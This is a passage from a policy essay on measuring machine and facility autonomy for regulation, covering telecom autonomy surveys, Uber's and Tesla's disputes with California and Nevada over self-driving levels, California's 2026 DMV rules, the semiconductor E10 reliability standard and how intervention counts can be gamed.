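Surveys of the telecom industry disagree about how autonomous its networks are. TM Forum's March 2026 progress report puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. In TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21 percent said their company was at Level 3 or above overall. But Tejas Rao, a managing director at the consulting firm Accenture, told Fierce Network that the firm's survey of "a few hundred" telecom executives found about 79 percent of operators at Level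 0 or 1.

Other results fall in between or depend on which operations are counted. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, found that more than two thirds of operators had not passed Level 2, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, only 6 percent of operators report having a highly autonomous network. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* analyzes scores from the 45 operators that had used TM Forum's questionnaire. The operations they tested in 2025 averaged 3.7, but Bain places most operators at Level 1 or 2 across all their operations.

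Much of the gap between 3.7 and 1 or 2 probably comes from selection, since operators choose which operations to test and have reason to start with the ones they have automated best. Selection doesn't explain why TM Forum and Accenture disagree, because both asked about companies as a whole. Their samples may differ, and respondents may have had different ideas of what an overall level means. Neither organization is neutral, because TM Forum promotes the scheme and Accenture sells automation services to operators that are behind. TM Forum also concluded in the same March report that its questionnaire was too subjective and too general, and it is working on improvements.

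An error of one or two levels is tolerable in a voluntary benchmark, but a law that took effect at Level 2 would cover most of the industry if TM Forum is right and perhaps a fifth of it if Accenture is right.

### Combining many grades into one

Even with perfect measurements, somebody would have to decide how to combine the grades for separate operations into one grade for the facility. In Bain's figures, the average score is 3.9 for saving energy, 2.7 for managing faults and 1.9 for changing the network's equipment or configuration. A law that applies from Level 3 would cover an operator with exactly those scores if it used the highest score, but not if it used the lowest score or the average of about 2.8.

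Huang and colleagues worked on the same problem for robots without solving it. They generally favored weighted averages, but their example shows how fragile these are. A subtask scores 6 on one measure, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. They multiply each score by its weight, add the results and divide by the number of scores:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

Dividing by the total weight, 2.2, would have given about 7.1. The group had not decided whether the weights should add up to a fixed total. It also noticed that a robot scoring 5 on all three axes has the same sum as one scoring 2 for its mission, 5 for its environment and 8 for human independence, although the second robot does a much simpler job with much less help. The group generally thought that a single number oversimplifies.

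In some cases the group preferred the lowest score to the average. A robot that perceives its surroundings poorly cannot carry out complex maneuvers, however well it plans them, so its grade should be no higher than its perception score. The same reasoning applies to a facility that might have to run without people. A plant that does everything automatically except replace its pump seals will eventually stop, even though its average score would be high.

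But the lowest score is a poor warning that a network is becoming less dependent on people. TM Forum lists 11 main network operations, from planning to complaint handling. An operator could fully automate ten of them, dismiss the staff who did that work and keep the same lowest score. If the safeguard depends partly on a large, skilled workforce, a law would need staffing records as well as technical grades, to track how many people each operation needs and what they know how to do.

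### Why companies want high grades

At present, a high autonomy level is a selling point. TM Forum presents validation as a way for early adopters to show off their lead, and it issued 37 certificates in November 2025. Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, warned in TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* that if operators assessed themselves, "by 2025 I believe every CSP [communications service provider] will reach Level 4". Qian proposed outside review instead.

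A legal limit would reverse this incentive. Companies would gain by claiming less autonomy than their systems have, and reviewers trained to catch exaggeration might not be much help. An operator that wants a TM Forum certificate chooses the operation and supplies the evidence, so it could understate its autonomy by leaving something out, which is easier than proving something untrue. A company could also try to lower its rating by having an employee approve each of the system's decisions, even if the approval took a second and changed nothing, because human confirmation is part of what distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 on ABB's scale.

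Performance tests have a similar weakness. A humanoid that grasps 90 objects out of 100 has shown that it can meet the Chinese standard. If the law restricted robots above that mark and a robot grasped only 60, an inspector would have to find out whether it could do no better or its maker had set it to miss.

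## Can a company escape a rule by choosing its level?

A company can try to stay below a legal threshold by under-declaring, or claiming less autonomy than its system has. Uber and Tesla each argued that cars they called self-driving fell outside California's 2012 law on autonomous cars. Uber gave up after a week. Tesla has kept its classification for more than five years, and in 2026 it applied to run a "fully autonomous" service in Nevada.

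### Uber in San Francisco

California's Vehicle Code defines autonomous technology by its "capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. It excludes driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control if they cannot drive without someone actively controlling or monitoring the car. Companies that test under a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must send the department accident reports.

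On December 14, 2016, Uber introduced self-driving Volvos to the public in San Francisco without a permit. Each car had a driver and an engineer in the front seats, ready to take over in situations such as construction zones and left turns across traffic. The California DMV threatened legal action the same day. Two days later, Anthony Levandowski, the head of Uber's self-driving work, told reporters that the cars were not capable of driving without active control or monitoring, and that the testing rules therefore did not apply. According to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016), Levandowski compared Uber's cars to those with Tesla's Autopilot, thousands of which were driving around the Bay Area without a permit. Twenty other companies, including Tesla, had permits for 130 test cars.

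Uber's argument depended on the word "capability", since a car that needs somebody to watch it arguably can't drive without monitoring. But nearly every prototype needs somebody to watch it, and the legislature required test drivers to do so. If having a driver watch it excluded a car from the definition, no company would ever need the permit for testing with a driver.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, had followed the drafting of the law. In Stanford CIS's *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco*, he says a lawyer could argue that Uber was following the letter of the law, though the permits were meant as an interim step toward a public launch. He also remembers discussing this loophole in 2012.

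The dispute ended on December 21, when the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. The DMV said they "were not properly marked as test vehicles", assuming the answer to the question in dispute. KQED could not establish whether Uber stopped driving them before or after the revocation. By then the mayor had criticized the company and a video had shown one of its cars running a red light. The DMV offered to speed up a permit application, and Uber said it was looking for somewhere else to use the cars.

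Uber withdrew before any court ruled on its interpretation of the statute. The DMV won because it controlled the registrations of a small, conspicuous fleet with a single owner. A company could still make the same argument from the statute's wording.

### Why Tesla says Level 2

Tesla's position is harder to dismiss. Most of its cars belong to customers, who use them for everyday trips, and Tesla has told the California DMV since 2020 that the software it markets as Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 feature. Records released by the California DMV (2021) describe a March 2021 call about the version then in testing, which could drive on city streets. Tesla had it in 824 cars, 753 with employees and 71 with other people, and was about to double that number.

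Tesla's representatives told the DMV that they were "firmly in L2". To reach a higher level, they said, the system would have to drive something like one or two million miles per driver intervention. Elon Musk, the chief executive, had been predicting Level 5 by the end of the year, but CJ Moore, speaking for Tesla on the call, said Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". The company promised to seek permits if it developed a feature at Level 3 or above.

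This is a reasonable safety argument. If a car still makes mistakes, its driver should watch the road, and a higher level would suggest that the driver could stop watching. A regulator cannot assume that every company declaring a low level is trying to avoid the rule. But the mileage figure was Tesla's own test, since SAE's levels depend on design intent rather than failure rates. Tesla also said that its team would know well in advance when the software was approaching Level 3 performance, so the DMV was depending on the company to report that it had reached Level 3.

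The DMV at first agreed that the software fell outside its rules. In January 2022, its director, Steve Gordon, told a state legislator that it was reconsidering. techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* quotes his reasons, none of which depended on Tesla's own description of the feature: recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, open federal investigations and the opinions of outside experts.

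### A limousine permit for a robotaxi

The classification became more valuable to Tesla when it started selling rides. In March 2025 a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, gave Tesla a charter-party carrier permit, the type that limousine companies hold. Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is 'not operating an autonomous vehicle service'* reports a podcast interview in which Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director at the commission, explained the reasoning. Tsen said that because Tesla's system is Level 2, below the state's threshold, the person in the driver's seat "is the driver" and "not a safety driver". Tsen compared the service to an ordinary Uber driver using Tesla's software.

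Companies with autonomous vehicle permits, such as Waymo and Zoox, have to give the commission detailed data on every trip, including locations, passengers, miles traveled and time spent idling. They also have to report "stoppage events", in which a car gets stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote intervention. The public can read the results in quarterly reports. Tesla does not have to supply any of this for its California rides.

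Tesla argued that extending these reports to Level 2 ride services would be "burdensome", and that its system with a driver is safer than a driver alone. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that the data would settle the safety claim. Tesla's objection has some force, because a rule covering every Level 2 ride could apply to anyone who drives for Uber in a car with lane centering and adaptive cruise control. Waymo has pushed for broader reporting, and would benefit from seeing a competitor's figures.

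The exemption removes the evidence needed to check whether it is still right. Frequent corrections by Tesla's drivers would support the Level 2 label, and very rare ones would raise doubts about it, but the commission does not collect this information from the company. A law on factories would have the same problem if it required a plant to report its staffing and breakdowns only after the plant had declared itself autonomous.

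### The case about the names

In November 2023 the California DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses over its advertising. It objected to the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days.

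On December 16, the California DMV accepted the judge's finding that the terms were misleading but softened the penalty, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla replaced that name in Europe with "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections, but kept it in the United States.

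The ruling protects buyers, but it does little to prevent under-declaring and may help a company that does it. The DMV's case depended on the claim that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either when Tesla advertised them or at the time of the ruling. Tesla gives the same reason for not needing an autonomous vehicle permit. A company can be penalized under advertising law for telling customers that a product does more than it can, but it may avoid needing a permit by telling a regulator that the product does less. Giving the product a modest name helps the company avoid both the penalty and the permit, and leaves less evidence that it is working toward a higher level of automation.

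Electrek reports that in February 2026 Tesla told the utilities commission that its ride services in Austin and the Bay Area used a Level 2 system, with drivers in the cars and remote operators. In the same filing, Tesla defended its right to market such a service as "driverless" and a "Robotaxi".

### "Fully autonomous" in Nevada

Four months later, Tesla asked Nevada for permission to run a service at the other end of the scale. The state's motor vehicle department had allowed it to test autonomous vehicles there since September 2025, after processing its application in nine days, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. Tesla needed a second permit to charge passengers. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026), dated June 5, records a request to run up to 5,000 vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, during the first 12 months.

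The Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (2026) limits this permit to companies that connect paying passengers to "fully autonomous" vehicles, so a company that called its cars Level 2 could not use it. The permit exempts its holder from the chapters of state law that govern other passenger carriers, but the holder must inspect each car every year, keep trip records for three years and report crashes. The crash reports are confidential. Tesla would therefore need a higher classification to operate under the Nevada permit, although the same change would bring it more public reporting in California.

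The two declarations do not necessarily contradict each other, since a car with a driver in San Francisco can run a different feature from an empty one in Las Vegas. Tesla may also have improved its software between February and the planned launch. But in each state Tesla declared the level that suited the permit it wanted, and neither declaration shows how much the two systems differ.

Press reports disagree about how many cars Nevada allowed, because the Authority made two decisions within a month:

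- An interim order of July 27 permitted "a maximum fleet of ten (10) fully autonomous vehicles" on the Las Vegas Strip. Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, quotes the order, and Fortune (2026) reported the same figure. Both articles appeared on August 19.
- On August 20 the commissioners unanimously approved the full application for up to 5,000, as the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) announced. Waymo and a company called Aviari each received approval for up to 1,000.

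*Tesla gets Nevada approval for up to 5,000 Robotaxis* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the second decision replaced the first. The correct figure is therefore 5,000, but this is a limit for the first 12 months, not the number of cars on the road. The Authority would issue the permit only after its staff had verified that Tesla met the conditions.

The interim order also required "appropriate human supervision" of the ten cars. Nevada evidently thought a vehicle could be fully autonomous and still have a person supervising it, which Uber had said was impossible under California's law.

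### Aspirational and functional levels

In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, Smith (2021) proposed dealing with both companies by distinguishing between two levels that a system under development can have. Its *functional* level is what the developer assumes it can do now, and its *aspirational* level is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Uber's cars in 2016 worked like driver assistance, since people had to watch them, but Uber was trying to build cars that would not need watching. Smith thinks the testing law has to follow the aspirational level, because a system in testing has by definition not yet reached its goal.

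To fit this into the wording of the statute, Smith separates being able to do something from being able to do it safely. A child may be able to drive a car, but not safely. A prototype can likewise have the "capability" to drive unmonitored and still need a test driver, because nobody has yet shown that it can do so safely.

In 2016 Smith did not think this reasoning clearly applied to Tesla. Uber was running its cars to develop its technology, while Tesla owners were using theirs to get places, and Tesla did not call the cars self-driving. By 2021 Tesla was calling its software "Full Self-Driving" and describing it as a "beta", a version still in testing. It had chosen customers to try the software and told them to pay constant attention. The statute lets a manufacturer designate non-employees as test drivers, so Smith concluded that these customers were test drivers and that Tesla was breaking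 the law.

The distinction answers Uber's argument well, because it makes the watching driver irrelevant. It works less well against Tesla, because Smith's evidence of aspiration came largely from Tesla's name for the product and Musk's statements about it, and a company can change its wording. "Tesla Assisted Driving" with no "beta" attached would give a regulator much less evidence. Smith also acknowledges that testing and ordinary use are becoming harder to tell apart as companies send new software to cars already on the road. And many carmakers that sell driver assistance presumably hope to sell self-driving cars one day, so if that hope were enough to require a test permit, a great many ordinary cars would need one.

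A factory's functional level can also rise above its aspirational level. Suppose a company replaces its forklift drivers with robots one year, its inspectors the next and its mechanics a few years later, always to cut costs and never planning to run the plant without people. The aspirational level stays low throughout, so a rule based only on aspiration would miss the plant. But if the rule considered only function, it would not apply to a plant designed to run without people until the design worked, after the owner had already spent the money and dismissed the staff. A threshold would need to apply to a facility if either level reaches it.

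### California's new definition

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted a rule along these lines, which it had proposed in April 2025 and revised twice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the final wording, and its *Express Terms* (2026), a marked-up draft, shows what the rule replaced.

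| | Earlier regulation | Regulation of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicles count | Those with technology that makes them capable of Level 3, 4 or 5 | Those "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5 |
| Driver-assistance features | Expressly excluded if they need constant control or active monitoring | No separate exclusion |
| A person watching from inside a test vehicle | Makes no difference if the person is the manufacturer's employee, contractor or designee | Makes no difference, whoever the person is |
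| Evidence of the level | Not specified | The DMV "may rely on any relevant information available to the department" |

The regulation gives three examples of relevant information: demonstrations by the manufacturer, "reports from other regulatory agencies" and "media sources". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the examples are meant to give companies a clearer idea of what the department may use, and that the list is not exhaustive. The examples closely resemble the evidence Gordon cited in 2022, so the clause seems to give the DMV a firmer legal basis for something it was already doing.

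The phrase "designed with the goal" is close to Smith's aspirational level, and it makes media reports more useful than they might appear. Musk's prediction of Level 5 was good evidence of what Tesla was trying to build, even though it was poor evidence of what the software could do in 2021, as the company's own staff told the DMV. Under the new wording, a company's goal can count even when its public claims about the system are false.

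The change in how the rule describes the person inside the car also matters for Tesla. The earlier text covered people who worked for the manufacturer or whom it had designated, which left room to argue about whether ordinary customers counted. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) described a test vehicle as one that the manufacturer alone operates for testing. The final text dropped that restriction, so a customer's car could in principle be a test vehicle if it meets the definition of an autonomous vehicle.

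That proviso leaves companies room to argue that the definition doesn't cover their vehicles. The definition's first sentence requires that a vehicle "is capable of operating without" a person's active control or monitoring. The alternative, that the vehicle is designed with that goal, appears only in the next sentence. In the 2025 proposal, the DMV explained that the alternative applied to both. A company's lawyers could argue that the first sentence still requires present capability, which would revive Uber's argument. They could also cite the Vehicle Code's exclusion for driver assistance, since an agency can remove an exclusion from its own regulation but not from a statute.

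The evidence clause is limited because the DMV "may" use outside information but has no duty to look for it, and the rule does not specify how much evidence is enough. There are many videos and news reports of cars on public streets, but there would be far fewer of a machine hall behind a fence. To enforce an equivalent rule for factories and data centers, regulators would need other records, such as payrolls, repair contracts and electricity bills, and a right to go inside.

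The rule may be changed or repealed. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued in August 2026 to have the regulations repealed, days before the DMV issued the first permits for testing self-driving trucks.

### Four moves to expect

Most of the ways around a threshold in these cases would also be available to the owner of a factory or data center.

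- A company can add a nominal human. Uber relied on the people in the front seats of its cars. A factory's watchman would serve the same purpose, as would a data center technician who clicks "approve" before robots replace each failed server.
- It can relabel the system. Tesla's California service is a chauffeur service for the purposes of its permit and a robotaxi in its marketing. A factory could describe software that runs the whole plant as "operator support", and a data center could list its repair robots as tools belonging to the one technician on duty.
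- It can narrow the declared conditions. In Las Vegas the regulator imposed narrow limits, but a company could volunteer them to obtain lighter treatment. A factory might declare unattended running only for eight-hour night shifts when the same machines could continue for a month, or a data center might declare automatic repair for only one type of server. Nevada's safeguard is to require approval before an operator changes its conditions.
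- It can move to another state. Uber looked for a new home for its cars as soon as California revoked their registrations. A manufacturer could keep a fully staffed plant in a strict state and build the automated one across the border. The owner of a data center could do so even more easily, because most of its customers never need to visit the building.

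## Can a law count how often people intervene?

A regulator who doesn't trust a company's description of its own machines could instead count how often people intervene. A machine that people often correct, restart or repair presumably depends on them more than one they rarely touch. California counted interventions in self-driving cars for more than a decade and stopped in 2026. The chip industry has counted them in its factories for longer and with more success, though for a different purpose.

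### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their "disengagements" to the DMV every year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition. A disengagement occurred when the self-driving mode switched off because of a detected failure, or when safety required the test driver to switch it off and take control immediately. Companies also reported their miles in autonomous mode, so anyone could calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

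The last of these reports cover the year to November 30, 2025. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in California during that year. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Companies' counts were hard to compare partly because the definition of a disengagement depended on judgment. Suppose two companies test identical software for 10,000 miles each, and it makes two dangerous mistakes in each company's cars. One company tells its drivers to wait until something goes wrong, and it reports two disengagements. The other tells its drivers to take over near every school, which they do 50 times. It reports 52 disengagements if it decides that safety required those takeovers, and two if it doesn't. The number would also depend on whether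 a company tested on quiet suburban roads or in central San Francisco.

The count also gave every event the same weight. In October 2021, a rare rounding error shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai test car, which hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. That failure adds one to a simple count, the same as a cautious takeover outside a school.

The count left out large parts of the industry. Companies didn't have to report disengagements on private roads, in other states, in systems below Level 3 or in services running under a commercial deployment permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly, but it didn't have to report disengagements in its commercial service. Tesla didn't have to report its customers' disengagements either, because it had declared their software to be Level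 2.

The method was also becoming outdated. In the final year, nearly half of the test miles (4.192 million) were driven without a driver in the car. A count of takeovers works best when somebody is in the car, ready to take over. Without that person, human help comes from control centers, tow trucks and repair depots, and the old reports were not designed to measure that help.

### What replaced the count

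Regulations California adopted in April 2026 abolished disengagement reports. In its statement of reasons, the state's DMV says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies had asked for a narrower measure, arguing that they had to report many harmless events. Companies now send monthly reports on several kinds of event.

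| Measure | What a company reports | What it reveals about dependence on people | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | How often the system fails and a person has to drive | Precautionary takeovers |
| Immobilizations | Each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it | How often cars need rescuing, how long they wait and who moves them | Cars stuck off the road, and stops that end without a rescue |
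| Hard braking | Each time a test car's system brakes beyond a set force on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Nothing directly | All human work |
| Miles traveled | Total miles in autonomous mode | Nothing alone, but it allows rates | All human work |

The change makes sense for safety, but it removes evidence needed for a law on dependence. When a driver takes over near a school as a precaution, the company is still relying on a person's judgment there, even though the takeover may reveal nothing about the software's faults.

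The count of immobilizations is the most useful of the new measures because it includes the work of recovering stranded cars, which the SAE levels leave out. Previously, the DMV learned of immobilizations only from social media and news reports. However, the definition is narrow. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. But the California State Assembly reports that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. If a car set off again by itself, or after a remote assistant's advice, its stop would probably not count as an immobilization.

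People can also cause the stops. In 2023, activists disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Somebody had to remove each cone, but that is little evidence of whether the car could have operated in a world without people.

The hard-braking rule is the most precise of the four. It applies when a car loses at least 3 meters per second of speed while braking at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. A sensor can measure all of this without human judgment. But the event involves no human work, and a law on dependence would need to determine whether a person's help was necessary, which is much harder than measuring deceleration.

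None of the monthly reports covers routine repairs, cleaning or charging. The California DMV asks companies to describe their maintenance and remote assistance in the safety case that supports a permit application, but not to count the repairs or the calls for advice.

### How the chip industry counts assists

Chip factories use a more disciplined method, the E10 standard. SEMI, the trade association for their suppliers, first published it in 1986. The standard divides a machine's time into six states and defines measures of the machine's reliability. Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification for Definition and Measurement* reports that chipmakers and their suppliers use the standard when they negotiate purchases and service contracts.

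Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, sets out the definitions then in use. An *assist* is an unplanned interruption that meets three conditions:

- A human operator or a host computer restarts the machine.
- Nobody replaces any parts, apart from specified consumables.
- The machine then runs within its specifications.

Any other unplanned interruption is a *failure*. For example, it is an assist when an operator straightens a stuck wafer tray and presses a button, but a failure when the operator finds a broken motor and a technician replaces it.

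The mean time between assists is the number of hours divided by the number of assists, and the mean time between failures works the same way. Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 hours with 16 assists and 4 failures:

mean time between assists = 1,000 ÷ 16 = 62.5 hours

mean time between failures = 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 hours

mean time between all interruptions = 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 hours

Weidman had been the reliability engineer at a company whose machines coated wafers with metal. The company's specification was 250 hours between failures. The machine in this example would meet that specification even though it needed a restart or repair every 50 hours.

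Weidman's figures came mainly from reports by the supplier's field engineers, who recorded a fault when a customer called or when they saw it themselves. The reports were incomplete, and Weidman notes that actual unplanned maintenance was higher. Assists are probably the easiest events to miss, since an operator who frees a tray in 30 seconds has little reason to call the supplier. Factories can also track a machine's state automatically with a companion standard that Pomorski describes. Software can reliably record when a machine stopped and restarted, but somebody may still have to record whether the restart needed a new part.

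Chipmakers and their suppliers shared an interest in good data but took years to agree on how to count. Trio (1997), in *SEMI E10-96*, explains that they had used inconsistent terms and methods, which made their reports inaccurate. E10 was a guideline until the 1996 edition made it a full standard and added a section on statistics. SEMI has since completely rewritten it twice. SEMI's summary of the current (2022) edition lists measures of failures but none of assists.

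Chipmakers and their suppliers also have a reason to check each other's figures, because the supplier would like to blame a stop on the operator and the chipmaker would like to blame the machine. A law on dependence might lack this check, because a factory owner and its robot supplier could both gain from making the factory look dependent on people.

E10 was also built to judge machines, and several of its rules would hide human work:

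- A restart by a host computer can count as an assist, so a machine might record hundreds of assists without a person touching it.
- Repair time is the time that passes, not the number of hours people work. Ten technicians who take an hour add the same amount as one technician who takes an hour.
- The counts exclude planned maintenance. Weidman's machines spent about 7 percent of their time in it, or nearly 12 hours of a week of continuous running.

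The exclusion of planned maintenance matters most, because a company could combine 20 small repairs into one long maintenance day without saving any labor. INFICON's *Improve Fab Cycle Time by Tracking the Right Equipment Reliability Metrics* describes a related problem. A factory that focuses on the time between failures may postpone maintenance to keep a machine running, and then have a much longer breakdown. A three-day wait for a spare part and a ten-minute repair each count as one failure.

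The word "assist" is also unsafe to copy into a statute, because its definitions conflict. In circuit-board assembly, according to I-Connect007, it means the routine human help that a machine needs during normal production, such as loading boards, and excludes errors. Under E10, an assist must be unplanned. A law that limited machines by their "assists" could therefore count routine help in one factory and unplanned help in another.

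### How long a test has to be

Suppose a law applied to any machine that needs people less than once per 1,000 hours. If an inspector watches a machine for 1,000 hours and nobody intervenes, that could easily be luck.

The usual way to allow for luck is to treat interventions as a Poisson process. This assumes that they happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. The probability of seeing none is then:

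probability of no interventions = e^(−rate × hours)

A machine that needs an average of one intervention per 1,000 hours has a 37 percent chance (e^(−1)) of running for 1,000 hours without one. To be 95 percent confident that a machine's true rate is lower, an inspector needs an intervention-free run so long that a machine at the threshold rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing it. That takes about 3,000 hours, because e^(−3) is about 5 percent. This is 125 days of continuous running, or 75 weeks at 40 hours a week.

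The same arithmetic shows how little a short trial can establish. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that require a company to test an ordinary-sized car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing without one. If the system never failed in those miles, the company could claim with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate was below one per 16,700 miles.

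Real machines often don't meet the Poisson assumptions. Waymo's 1,593 stops in San Francisco were not independent, because one power cut caused them. The rate may not stay constant either. ASTM, a standards organization, warns that failure rates can rise or fall over a product's life, and that a reliability test may depend on an assumption about how failures are distributed. A robot with a joint that always wears out after 4,000 hours could pass a 3,000-hour test perfectly and still need a mechanic six weeks later. This kind of error matters especially for a law on dependence, because wear creates much of the repair work that software can't do.

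### Interventions per hour of what?

Any rate also needs a denominator. *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM)* (Sun) reports that SEMI's 2021 revision widened its choice of denominators by adding measures based on the work a part has done, such as the number of pulses a laser has fired. This is sensible engineering, but in a law the choice of denominator could decide whether a facility falls above or below the threshold.

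In a hypothetical factory cell, four robots make 60 parts an hour around the clock, and people intervene twice in a 30-day month, or 720 hours of operation. In a hypothetical warehouse, 500 robots each work 20 hours a day and make 30 deliveries an hour, and people intervene five times a day.

| Denominator | Factory cell | Warehouse fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that the whole facility runs | 2.8 per 1,000 hours | 250 per 1,000 hours |
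| Hours that each robot runs, added together | 0.7 per 1,000 robot-hours | 0.5 per 1,000 robot-hours |
| Tasks completed | 1 per 21,600 parts | 1 per 60,000 deliveries |

With a threshold of one intervention per 1,000 hours, both facilities look dependent on people if the law counts facility hours, but autonomous if it counts robot-hours. The warehouse needs someone to intervene every four hours, but an individual robot goes 2,000 hours, or 100 working days, between interventions. Counting tasks favors whichever company divides its work into smaller pieces. If the warehouse started counting each pickup and each drop-off as a separate task, its interventions per task would halve without any change in how the robots work.

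Facility hours show whether a site could be left alone, and robot-hours show how reliable each machine is, but neither measures how much labor the site uses. If each of the five daily interventions took 20 minutes, one part-time worker could look after all 500 robots. Staffing records would therefore have to include the hours people worked.

The denominator also changes how long a test takes. The factory cell would need more than four months to complete 3,000 facility hours, while the warehouse's 500 robots could complete 3,000 robot-hours in six hours. The short test is fair for a software fault that could occur in any robot at any moment, but it can't show whether a robot would last a week, because each one runs for only six hours.

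### Needless interventions

A company that wanted to stay below a limit on autonomy would want to record many interventions. Although reducing the number takes years of engineering, the company could raise it by having a worker press a button.

The problem is worse because a few needless interventions can delay or change a test's result. If the inspector has to prove that a plant needs fewer than one intervention per 1,000 hours, one needless intervention lengthens the required test from about 3,000 hours to about 4,740, or roughly ten more weeks. A second lengthens it to about 6,300. If the owner instead has to prove that the plant needs people more often than the threshold, seven interventions in 3,000 hours are enough, because a plant exactly at the threshold would have seven or more only about 3 percent of the time. The owner could then falsely show dependence by pressing a button seven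 times in about four months.

According to figures from I-Connect007, a circuit-board line that places 40,000 components an hour loses 667 placements when it stops for a minute. With 500 components on each board, the owner would lose about nine boards to seven one-minute stops, out of the 240,000 that the line could make in 3,000 hours. If the worker approved something while the line kept running, the owner would lose no boards.

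Banning interventions made in bad faith wouldn't solve the problem, because people also intervene needlessly in good faith. Test drivers took over as a precaution long before any law gave their employers a reason to encourage it. An inspector would struggle to tell from the number of interventions whether a company was being cautious or trying to get around the law.

### Counting only the interventions that kept output going

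A natural remedy is to count an intervention only if output would have stopped without it. Container ports have a working measure of this kind, TIC 4.0's *Frequency of Unplanned Assignment Interruption (FUAI)*, which counts an equipment fault only if it interrupts a job in progress and no equivalent machine is available to take over immediately. A companion measure, *Unplanned Assignment Interruption Duration (UAID)*, measures the time from the recorded failure to the first productive move after a swap or repair. A port can calculate both from its records, without guessing what would have happened otherwise.

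This would exclude a worker who approves decisions on a line that never stops. But it would also exclude much necessary work. Suppose one robot in the warehouse breaks down each day and there are 50 spares. Without repairs, deliveries would continue at full speed for 50 days before starting to slow down, so none of the repairs in that time would count. Greasing a bearing raises the same problem, because without it the machine would have run that day but might have seized six months later. The law would have to specify how far ahead to look, and a short period would leave out most maintenance.

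An owner could also program stops deliberately. If the software halts a line every hour until a worker presses "continue", output would cease without that worker, so the intervention passes the test even though a timer could do the same job. An inspector would have to examine the software to establish why the line was waiting and whether a computer could have restarted it. Even then, the company could give a plausible safety reason for the pause.

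Replaying an event in simulation without the human may not reliably show whether the intervention was needed. Under a limit on autonomy, a company could use its own simulator to argue that each button press had averted a shutdown, and few inspectors would be able to prove the simulator wrong. The California DMV has rejected such evidence in the reports it requires. Companies must report every relevant system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened.

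Physical repairs would be better evidence. When a technician replaces a pump seal, an inspector can examine the old seal, the invoice for the new one and the gap in the pump's operating record. An owner could still replace good seals to raise the count, but this costs more than pressing a button and leaves more for an inspector to find. Counting repairs that use parts would also measure the work that software is least able to replace. The records would need to show whether a person or a robot did each repair, since robots can also fit seals.

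The most direct way to test whether a machine needs help is to withhold it. An inspector could choose stops at random, ask the staff to wait, and see whether the machine recovers on its own. This would expose an operator who habitually steps in after 30 seconds on a machine that restarts itself after 60. The test would miss a production line programmed to wait until someone presses a button, and waiting could be dangerous in a chemical plant.

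The problem is less severe if the law relies only on low counts. An owner can easily add unnecessary interventions but can't easily skip necessary ones, so a low count over a long period is good evidence that a plant rarely needs people. A high count may mean only that people were there. The law could treat a low count as enough to bring a plant under the limit, and require an owner with a high count to produce other evidence that the plant depends on people.

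## Which machines may already run unattended, and for how long?

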